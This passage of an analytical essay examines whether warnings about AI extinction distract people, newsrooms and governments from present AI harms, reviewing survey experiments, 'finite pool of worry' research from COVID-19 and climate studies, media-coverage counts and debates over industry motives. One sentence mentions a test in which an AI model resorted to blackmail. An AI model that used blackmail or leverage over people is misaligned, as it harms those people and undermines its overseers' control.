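In the same study, though, the existential headlines seemed to make present harms look more likely, by 0.36 points. If concern depends on both likelihood and impact, this rise roughly cancels the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact. For someone who would otherwise have rated a present harm 7 on both, the average changes would make the scores 7.36 and 6.58, and their product would fall from 49 to about 48. These ratings are not probabilities or death tolls, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it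 suggests that perceived impact can fall without reducing overall concern. The evidence for the rise in likelihood is weak, however, with an adjusted P value of 0.37.

Study 3 repeated the impact question with a new sample three weeks later and found a small rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points. Judging from the published P values, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about 1 in 100 pairs of studies, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference when the pair was chosen because its results disagreed.

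So the results may have differed for some reason other than chance. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. The change from one statement to the full set might also matter. Someone who rates a single present harm right after reading about extinction may compare it with extinction, while someone who rates a whole list may compare the items with one another. Both explanations are guesses, but Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data and code in a public archive, so another researcher could at least check whether the fall in Study 2 came mainly from the British half.

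### What the third study rules out

The lack of a significant effect in Study 3 doesn't mean there was no effect. The published estimate of 0.11 and P value of 0.45 are enough to calculate roughly how large an effect the study could have missed. The calculation below is not in Hoes and Gilardi's article.

A two-sided P value of 0.45 corresponds to an estimate about 0.755 standard errors away from zero. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, is therefore

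0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or about −0.18 to 0.40.

Study 3 is thus compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40 in the perceived impact of present harms. It is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42, because a study this precise would have had roughly an 80% chance of producing a significant result (before adjustment) if the true fall were that large. If the true fall were half as large, the chance would have been only about 30%, so Study 3 could easily have missed a small distraction effect on impact.

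The later study does not fully cancel the earlier one. If the standard error in Study 2 was about 0.15, the largest its P value allows, averaging the two estimates weighted by precision gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.06. This is compatible with no effect but leans towards mild distraction. The average is only a rough summary, because the two studies disagree more than they should if both were measuring the same thing.

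Study 3 used the same wording to measure AI's perceived capability for both kinds of harm, which allows a fairer test of whether one concern displaces the other. Existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability for existential harm by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. If that gain had come entirely at the expense of present harms, the capability rating for present harms should have fallen by about the same amount. It rose by 0.14, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.39 by the same method. This rules out one-for-one displacement, but not a loss of up to about a third of the gain. However, people can believe that AI is capable of any number of things at once, so this result provides little evidence about whether worry itself is limited, as the finite pool of worry hypothesis holds.

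A fall of 0.18 points would be trivial for one person, but large relative to the headlines' intended effect. The existential headlines moved beliefs about existential risk by only 0.31 points on a scale of the same length, so the side effect would be more than half as large. It might add up over years of headlines or fade by the next morning, and the experiments cannot show which.

### Less likely, but not clearly less worrying

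In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3, people thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and thought existential outcomes were less likely. They rated the two as about equal in impact. Every group thought existential outcomes were less likely, including the one that had just read about existential threats.

Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis of the ratings, a method that looks for the smallest number of underlying attitudes that could explain how people's answers rise and fall together. Existential risks and present harms loaded on different factors, which means that answers within each group were more closely related than answers across the groups. A single general unease about AI would have shown up as one factor. This is more direct evidence than any of the polls that people hold two attitudes rather than one. The experiments depended on this result, because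 a questionnaire that picked up only general unease could not have shown one concern growing as the other shrank. The factors may still be correlated, so people who score high on one could well score high on the other.

It is less clear what the comparison shows about worry. A University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The evidence for this is that they considered present harms more likely, but people can worry more about a less likely harm, as a homeowner might worry more about fire than burglary. The difference in likelihood is also to be expected. Biased decisions and misinformation from AI are already happening, so they are almost certain to happen within ten years, while extinction would have to happen by 2034 to count.

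The equal ratings for impact are odd. Human extinction would be incomparably worse than job losses, and the voters in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* rated existential dangers as much more damaging. Perhaps people who gave job losses an 8 or 9 had little room to rate extinction higher on a scale that stops at 10. Or some may have found extinction so far-fetched that they could not seriously consider how bad it would be if it happened. Either way, the scale seems a crude measure of how bad people think things are, and the distraction result in Study 2 came from that scale.

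### Other limits

By 2024, even the control group had probably heard the previous year's warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. If the 2023 publicity had already made present harms seem less important, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not have shown it.

Public opinion has also changed since then, especially among liberals, and an audience that finds extinction believable might react differently from one that mostly doesn't. Frightened readers could have less concern to spare for deepfakes, or they could become warier of everything AI does. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, but that doesn't make paid survey takers typical of the public. They may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

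The questionnaire may have hidden one form of distraction by reminding people of present harms. A woman who reads five stories about rogue AI may not think about biased policing for the rest of the day. But if a researcher asks her to rate biased policing, she will think about it again, and her answer may be the same as it would have been that morning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about attention. An open question after the headlines, such as what concerns people about AI, would be a better test, because those who had stopped thinking about present harms would not mention them.

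Averages can hide subgroups here, as they can in the polls. If a tenth of readers came to see bias as a minor issue and another tenth became more worried about it by the same amount, the average would not change. Those who dismiss bias might be few but include people who run foundations or write laws.

The groups in these experiments read about different subjects, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of telling readers that present harms are minor compared with extinction. Critics have most reason to fear that kind of message. Swoboda and colleagues, who doubt most of the distraction argument, concede that talk of existential risk could distract if it were very abstract, dealt only with AI systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly played down current harms.

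No group saw both kinds of headline, either. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's press release that public discourse should not be "either-or". That may be good advice, but the experiments did not test a message that follows it. Hoes says in the same release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is closer to what the two researchers found.

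Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, but the article reports only those on capability, likelihood and impact, leaving out some of the most relevant results. People also had to rank outcomes, which is a closer measure of priorities than any rating. Other unreported outcomes were support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed one, and signing is the only outcome of the 19 that is plainly an action. Without the rankings, the published figures do not show whether the headlines changed anyone's priorities.

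The article also doesn't estimate the reverse effect of present-harm headlines on beliefs about existential risk. The two effects may not be equal. Reading about wrongful arrests might make extinction seem like a distant abstraction, even if people who read about extinction still care about wrongful arrests. An estimate of the reverse effect would be as useful to advocates who focus on extinction as an estimate of the first is to their critics.

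### Longer and more recent exposures

No other team appears to have published a direct replication. Researchers who cite the experiments treat them as answering a narrow question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) takes them as evidence against the simple hypothesis that hearing about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but treats the effects on public agendas, funding and regulators' attention as unresolved.

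In a related experiment, participants read far more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all within one session, they gave 100 Americans without a background in computing a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a 2023 *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the results include only the 97 who passed a reading test.

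Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data fit a change in opinion versus no change. After the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, and the data favoured a change by a factor of more than 147,000. But on a combined measure of six questions about their expectations of AI replacing human work, covering doctors, teachers, experts and human contact, the data favoured no change by a factor of seven.

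This is mild evidence against the distraction hypothesis. After reading seven pages about catastrophe, people did not think AI was less likely to replace human workers, and they were more negative about AI's effect on society in general. But several of the work questions were about preferences, such as whether people would rather have a human doctor or an AI system, and none were about worry over losing a job. The packet's article on Hinton also covered false information online, so the packet was not purely about catastrophe. And because the before-and-after comparison had no control group, people may have changed their answers because they had spent half an hour thinking about AI, or because they could guess what the researchers expected.

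Hou and colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether the Doomsday packet changed beliefs about losing control of AI. Agreement with statements about loss of control fell by 0.14 points after people read the packet, but the statements had changed from mild ones, such as that AI can influence opinions, to stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Among control participants, who read neutral explanations of AI instead, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. Compared with them, the Doomsday readers ended up *more* inclined to believe in a loss of control. The questions about safety testing also changed, so the finding that the packet reduced confidence in testing (Bayes factor of 37) is less secure than the one about society, where the wording stayed the same.

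A longer encounter with the argument can also change people's beliefs substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend, and half had started at 50% or higher, so they were not typical of people who read headlines about AI. But if worry about extinction displaces other concerns, a shift this large should do so. The survey covered their estimates, their confidence in them, and how high a global priority the problem should be, but not bias, deepfakes or jobs, so it can't show whether their concern about present harms fell.

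## Is worry a limited supply?

People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry, although their attention may well be limited. The best evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when people in several countries thought and talked less about climate change, but most surveys found them about as worried about it as before. Studies of social media posts and a recent study of air pollution in China, however, suggest that the pandemic did displace some concern. Catastrophic AI risk and present AI harms are more closely related than a virus and climate change, so worry about one is more likely to spread to the other, but the two are also easier to compare.

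### Where the idea comes from

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that more worry about one threat means less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in 1991 that people's emotional resources are limited but renewable. Linville and Fischer were trying to explain why people generally prefer to spread emotional events over time instead of facing them all at once.

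Weber (2006) applied the idea to climate change, warning that vivid accounts of global warming might frighten people into caring about it but also reduce their concern about other risks. Critics of extinction talk say much the same about AI.

Weber's main evidence came from Argentine farmers who took part in a crop-choice exercise. They rated their worry about several things, including the climate and national politics, from 0 to 10. When the exercise added a forecast of bad growing weather, their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after.

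However, Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises* that there were only 14 farmers. With so few people, a measured correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.81 to just above zero.

Other early evidence came from comparing opinion before and after a shock. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious issue fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis took hold. That looks like one worry displacing another, but Ekinci and Van Lange note that politicians also changed what they said about the climate in those years.

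### Three predictions

The main alternative to the idea that worry is limited is affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat increases worry about others. Ekinci and Van Lange cite a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky as the classic demonstration. Worries may also be independent, so that a new one doesn't affect the existing ones.

Suppose a woman rates her worry about a pandemic at 3 out of 10 and her worry about climate change at 6. Then an outbreak raises her worry about a pandemic to 7.

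| Hypothesis | Worry about the pandemic | Worry about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool, with a fixed total of 9 points | 3 to 7 | 6 to 2 |
| Affect generalisation, with a quarter of the rise spreading | 3 to 7 | 6 to 7 |
| Independence | 3 to 7 | 6 to 6 |

The finite-pool hypothesis predicts this only if her pool was already full. If she could hold 15 points of worry, she could worry about the outbreak too, for a total of 13, and stay just as worried about the climate. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much worry a person can hold, so a survey that finds no displacement cannot quite refute it. Displacement and spillover could also happen together and cancel out, which would look like independence.

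Comparing different people can also mislead. Suppose an anxious man has 12 points of worry and a calm man has 6, and each divides his worry evenly between two threats. The anxious man gives each threat 6 points, and the calm man gives each 3. A researcher who surveyed them once would find that the man more worried about one threat is also more worried about the other, even though each man's supply of worry is limited. A better test is to follow the same people over time and see whether one worry shrinks when the other grows.

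### Worry about the climate during COVID-19

The pandemic was a natural experiment because it suddenly gave nearly everyone a new worry while the climate problem remained. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents rated climate change as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, ratings fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

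These questions measured beliefs about climate change, and people can believe it is as serious as ever while worrying about the virus instead. Youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires also happened between the surveys, and they might have offset any drop in concern caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues found little sign of this, since hearing about those events was unrelated to whether respondents' views had changed.

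A Norwegian survey asked people directly about worry in January 2020 and January 2021. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, analysed answers from 7,998 people. Worry about climate change fell slightly, mainly among people born before 1980. The average across everyone who answered in either year went from 3.48 to 3.39 out of 5.

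Gregersen and colleagues found that, among 2,065 respondents, worry about climate change had not fallen more in those who were more afraid of infection. It should have if fear of the virus had displaced worry about the climate. Those more worried about infection were slightly more worried about climate change. Still, Norway had few deaths and respondents were not very afraid of catching the virus, so they may not have been worried enough for one worry to displace another. The questions also covered only infection, so the study would not have detected people whose worry about losing a job had displaced their worry about climate change.

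In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. The team, which included Weber, wrote that there was no conclusive evidence for the finite pool of worry. They found that as people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about climate change did not.

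*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. When a person's worry about COVID-19 grew, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. This pattern is better evidence than a single survey because differences in temperament between people cannot explain it.

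The presentation concluded that "worry begets worry", but the tables published with *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* show only a very slight rise in worry about climate change as COVID-19 cases rose, and no detectable change in worry about terrorism. People reported thinking less about both. The climate result therefore fits a weak form of affect generalisation, and the terrorism result fits independence.

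A separate survey of 5,059 Americans, reported in the same tables, suggests that worry spreads to some issues but not others. With politics, age and income held constant, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with 0.49 extra points of worry about climate change and 0.17 about the economy. The figure for illegal immigration was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. If some people were more anxious than others about everything, all three figures should have been clearly positive. Americans who feared the virus may have seen climate change as a similar kind of threat. Or they may have belonged to communities that took both seriously, which the controls could miss because survey questions about party and ideology capture political outlook only roughly.

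In their first experiment, in May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange had 402 Britons read about either the dangers of COVID-19 or the history of doors. Those who read about COVID-19 became more anxious, but they were no more or less willing to act for the environment. A second experiment gave the same result for helping refugees. Both experiments measured action and intentions rather than worry about the environment or refugees, so they are only indirect evidence on whether worry is limited.

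### Attention did fall

The evidence is more consistent for a finite pool of attention, the hypothesis that attention to one threat reduces attention to others, whether or not worry changes. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022), Spisak, State and colleagues examined every link Americans shared on Facebook. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in spring 2020, then recovered briefly that autumn, when wildfires and drought set records.

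Sisco and colleagues found that when tweets and news articles about COVID-19 increased, so did those about the economy and unemployment, while those about climate change and terrorism decreased. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so articles often covered both the virus and unemployment.

A long loss of attention might reduce worry. In experiments by the psychologist Kellen Mrkva, people judged a threat to be more severe after focusing on it a few times for a few seconds. Mrkva warned in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) that losing attention could have severe consequences.

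Worry about climate change doesn't seem to have faded. Gregersen and colleagues cite surveys from the second half of 2021 that found record levels of it in several countries. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because beliefs become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. Newer or less familiar concerns, such as bias in hiring software, might fade more easily.

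### Why tweets and surveys disagree

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, concluded that worry itself is limited. Their *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022) found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people tweeted less about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had more users by then and there were more climate disasters to discuss.

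A later analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scored their emotional content with three tools and accounted for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and major political events. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again fell during surges of COVID-19. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, as one might expect if people were becoming less preoccupied with the pandemic. However, according to the paper, survey results seem to support a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

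The disagreement may arise partly because different people tweeted about climate change from month to month. Suppose 100 people post about it, 40 fearfully and 60 calmly. When the virus arrives, 20 of the fearful ones start posting about that instead. Only 20 of the remaining 80 climate posts are fearful, so the shift in attention has cut the fearful share from 40% to 25%, even though nobody has become less worried about the climate.

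People also choose what to say in public. Someone may be as frightened of climate change as ever but feel it would be tasteless to say so while hospitals are full. A survey avoids both problems by asking everyone the same question, whatever they would have chosen to talk about that day.

But a survey that asks about climate change also reminds people of it. Someone who has not thought about the climate for weeks may answer "very worried" because he sees himself as a person who worries about it. The tweets could then reflect a real decline in how often he feels worried, which would not show up in his survey answer. The surveys, particularly those that followed the same people, are better evidence of whether people stop *caring* about a threat, but neither source is very good evidence of whether it still troubles them from day to day.

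### Air pollution and other crises

Some recent survey evidence does favour a finite pool of worry. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, compared surveys of residents of Nanjing, China, from 2018–2019 and 2022. In 2022, residents considered air pollution less of a health risk and were more willing to accept it at every level the researchers asked about.

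Liu and colleagues conclude that the virus probably drew concern away from air pollution. The air had become cleaner during the pandemic, but this does not appear to explain the change, because the researchers' estimates of people's exposure to pollution did not predict how risky they thought it was, and residents reported about as many physical symptoms from pollution as before.

However, the two surveys questioned different people, the first face to face and the second online, at least three years apart. In that time, residents' trust in the government's ability to control pollution had grown. The researchers found no sign that trust explained the change either, but they cannot rule out that something else in those years did.

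Liu and colleagues also use the World Risk Poll, an international survey that asks people to name the greatest threat in their daily lives. Between 2019 and 2021, the share naming a health risk rose from 14.67% to 19.57%, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. Each person could name only one threat, so a larger share for health meant a smaller share for other answers. The figures therefore show a change in priority, which could have happened without anyone becoming less worried about pollution.

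Whether one worry displaces another may also depend on the crisis. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, though it describes the overall evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed.

### How far the results carry over to AI

If people could only worry about so much, COVID-19 should easily have displaced worry about climate change. The pandemic was killing people's relatives and keeping people indoors, while climate change seemed further away in time and place. Yet most of the surveys found little displacement. If talk of extinction distracts people from present AI harms, a danger that seems remote is displacing ones close at hand. Warnings about AI also take up far less of most people's lives than the pandemic did, so it would be surprising if they displaced more worry.

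The Nanjing study weakens this argument somewhat. It suggests that a more dramatic danger can reduce worry about a familiar, everyday harm like air pollution, and scams and biased decisions are everyday harms for some people too. But COVID-19 was also an everyday danger, and extinction from AI is not.

Spillover should be more likely when people think of two threats as related. Some worry seems to have spread between COVID-19 and climate change even though they have different causes and remedies. AI's present harms and catastrophic risks come from the same technology and often from the same companies. A parent who reads that a company's own researchers fear its next model may trust that company less with a child's homework. Worry could also spread from present harms to catastrophic risks. Liu and colleagues note that people often judge abstract risks by ones they have experienced, as when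 extreme weather shapes their view of climate change. Someone who has been fooled by a cloned voice may find it easier to imagine AI getting out of control. The AI experiments described earlier are loosely consistent with spillover, since in one study headlines about extinction led people to see AI as more capable of causing present harms.

Shared remedies could also bring the two concerns together. Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, call it "crowding-in" when a person who decides that one threat needs a strong government response becomes more likely to think the same of another. In April 2020 they randomly assigned American internet users to a survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them could select which of six policies they supported, three for each threat. People who supported policies against one threat were more likely to support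 policies against the other. With AI, a single policy could address both kinds of risk. For example, requiring companies to let outsiders test their models could reveal both discrimination and dangerous knowledge of biology.

The same experiment also produced evidence of competition. People who had just answered questions about the coronavirus gave more support to coronavirus policies, and those who had answered questions about climate change gave more support to climate policies. Answering a few questions shifted which policies people supported, even though they could choose as many as they liked. A story about AI that dwells on extinction might likewise leave readers more supportive of measures against extinction than of measures against bias, without changing how much they worry about either.

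Closely related risks can compete for concern because people compare them. People seldom ask whether a virus is worse than a hot summer, but they naturally ask which AI risk matters more, and bias may look small beside extinction. Remedies can also conflict, and people who see the conflict may feel they have to choose between the risks. Liu and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where people who fear both reactors and climate change have to weigh one against the other. Similarly, a law that allowed only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI models might make misuse less likely but give more power to the firms that critics of present harms most distrust.

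Political identity could separate the two concerns even without a conflict of that kind. In the American survey, people who were more afraid of COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change, but not about illegal immigration, which mattered more to Republicans. If people come to associate extinction risk with one political camp and bias with another, worry about one may not extend to the other, however much the two risks have in common.

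## Can news coverage and governments be distracted even if individuals are not?

Newspapers have limited space and governments have limited time, so warnings about extinction could distract them even if individuals stay just as worried about present harms. There is little sign so far that this has happened on a large scale. From 2022 to 2024, news outlets published far more about jobs, misinformation and discrimination than about extinction, and groups working on present harms kept winning grants after the warnings of 2023. But nobody has measured how much more attention present harms would have received without those warnings.

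### Where does the space come from?

Researchers who study agenda-setting, the influence of news media over which issues people think are important, often treat issues as competing for attention. *Junk News Bubbles* (2020) turns a classic account of this competition, by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, into a model of online attention. In the model, all issues start equal, and each rises or falls only through competition with the others. The model omits wars, earthquakes and other outside events by design.

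Attention to catastrophic AI risk may displace attention to other subjects rather than to present AI harms. If a newspaper publishes ten extra stories about extinction this month, it might make room by dropping ten stories about biased algorithms, ten about new chatbots or ten about football. The distraction hypothesis is right only if the newspaper drops the stories about bias.

The space for AI risk has also grown enormously. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "fear". They made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025. If a share *s* of the 2025 articles had been about existential risk, the rest would have made up 7.70% × (1 − *s*) of the newspaper. That is more than the entire 2016 figure unless *s* was above

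1 − 0.31 / 7.70 ≈ 0.96.

So even if extinction had filled 95% of the AI-risk coverage in 2025, other AI risks would still have had more space than in 2016. The count is too broad, because it would include an article that mentioned a chatbot and an unrelated banking crisis. AI also did far more in 2025 than in 2016, so coverage of its harms could have grown a good deal, but less than the harms did.

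A newspaper could cover both catastrophic AI risk and present harms and still have readers who mostly click on stories about extinction. *Quantifying time-dependent Media Agenda and Public Opinion by topic modeling* (2018) found that the public's interests were less varied than newspapers' coverage, especially when one topic was very attractive.

### How much coverage goes to extinction?

The broadest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

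| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, instructions for building weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
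| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk received a clear minority of the coverage, even though the period includes the open letters of 2023. But it received nearly four times as much as environmental damage, so a campaigner against data centres had more reason to complain than one concerned about jobs.

The 7.2% is a rough figure. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the harms, and it put about 15% of a test sample of 1,060 into plainly wrong categories. The study also counts instructions for biological weapons under content safety, so the share for catastrophic risk as a whole must be somewhat higher than 7.2%. Because the study pools nearly three years of data, it cannot show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

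Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same team, found that American outlets differed even when they covered the same category. Under AI safety and failures, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Yet liberals are the ones who have since grown more worried about extinction, so coverage evidently doesn't determine worry in any simple way.

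More recent studies also find that news coverage of AI emphasizes the present. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies stressed everyday uses and current effects of AI over possible futures. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that articles on generative AI in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed its effects on society and the economy.

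*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-measurement firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in 2026. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, March 2026) observed that people had largely stopped talking about extinction.

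Some present harms got more coverage as extinction got less, as one would expect if extinction stories had been crowding them out. But several scandals involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and a war between the United States and Iran that drew attention to military AI could also explain the increase. "Beyond human oversight" is also a loose category that doesn't necessarily mean catastrophe.

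Bias gained little attention from the change. It accounted for only 3% of the objections to AI that Sanchis counted, compared with 13% for job losses. Some articles about bias may be among the 32% that raised "ethical concerns", but the low figure suggests that extinction talk was not the main reason bias got little coverage.

Promotion of AI is a more likely distraction. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. In Sanchis's 2026 sample, senior executives, including chief executives, made up 55% of the commentators, while think tanks and non-profit organisations made up 3% and unions 1%. Coverage that quoted chief executives was the most positive and dealt mainly with productivity, innovation and growth.

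### Does extinction talk serve the industry?

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) is critics' most detailed recent case, and it is about lawmakers. Kayser-Bril wrote it in April for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that scrutinises automated decision-making. Tobacco companies fought regulation by calling for more research into whether cigarettes did harm. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead fight it by drawing attention to even greater harms that may come later.

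Anyone can check some of the claims in this case. Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, and none of them paused. Neither a 2016 American government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament (also noted in *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). She went on to praise the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

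These events show that officials had begun to talk about extinction, but not that present harms got less attention as a result. Officials can add one danger to their concerns without dropping the others, and the AI Act still became law in 2024. Companies also had commercial reasons to lobby against the Act whether or not anyone mentioned extinction.

The rest of the case is about motive. Kayser-Bril suggests that by pointing to the future, executives could make present harms seem small and portray themselves as the only people able to control their creations. The evidence is mostly that they stood to gain. Musk did allegedly set a precedent by promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. But that would be evidence about Musk rather than the industry. The failure to pause doesn't prove insincerity either, because an executive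 who feared AI might still refuse to stop while competitors carried on.

Swoboda and colleagues think the strategy would be a strange choice for companies, since frightening politicians is likely to bring more regulation. They point to a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted the public to fear its products would have little reason to do that. The objection is a good one, though the team is not neutral, since one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

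The same argument resumed in September 2026. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads one of its safety teams, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw this as either a blunder or "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hubinger had also said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to attract investors. People who have left AI companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton, give similar warnings.

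I think the dispute over motive matters less than either side suggests, because a sincere warning can use up a committee's time just as a cynical one can. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the idea of existential risk functions as a distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies, a charge that doesn't depend on intent. To support it, a critic would need evidence that governments would otherwise have done more about that concentration.

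Companies can also benefit from news coverage that presents AI as inevitable. A study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil found that they often presented it this way, though with an uncertain outcome. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by doing so. A reader who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to demand limits on it, whatever they believe about extinction.

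### What happened after the 2023 warnings?

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. One supposed effect is more investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Investors' money could also pay for work on present harms.

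They argue that concern about catastrophic risk has not distracted policymakers from present harms at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto is now weaker evidence, because California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, a year later. The state has now legislated on both kinds of risk, but we can't tell from the laws it passed which other bills failed to get a hearing.

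For trends in public attention and funding, the team relies on an analysis from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and leaned towards the side concerned with existential risk. It used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related topics, with overall interest in AI held constant. For most of them, the estimate was too close to zero to tell apart from no effect. Three of the exceptions point in different directions:

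- When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.
- Searches about copyright fell by 0.3.
- Searches about AI ethics fell by 0.1.

The two falls are weak evidence of distraction. All these estimates assume that nothing else drove both sets of searches, which is doubtful. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes research finding that news about generative AI spikes around breakthroughs and policy debates, and one spike could prompt searches for several topics at once.

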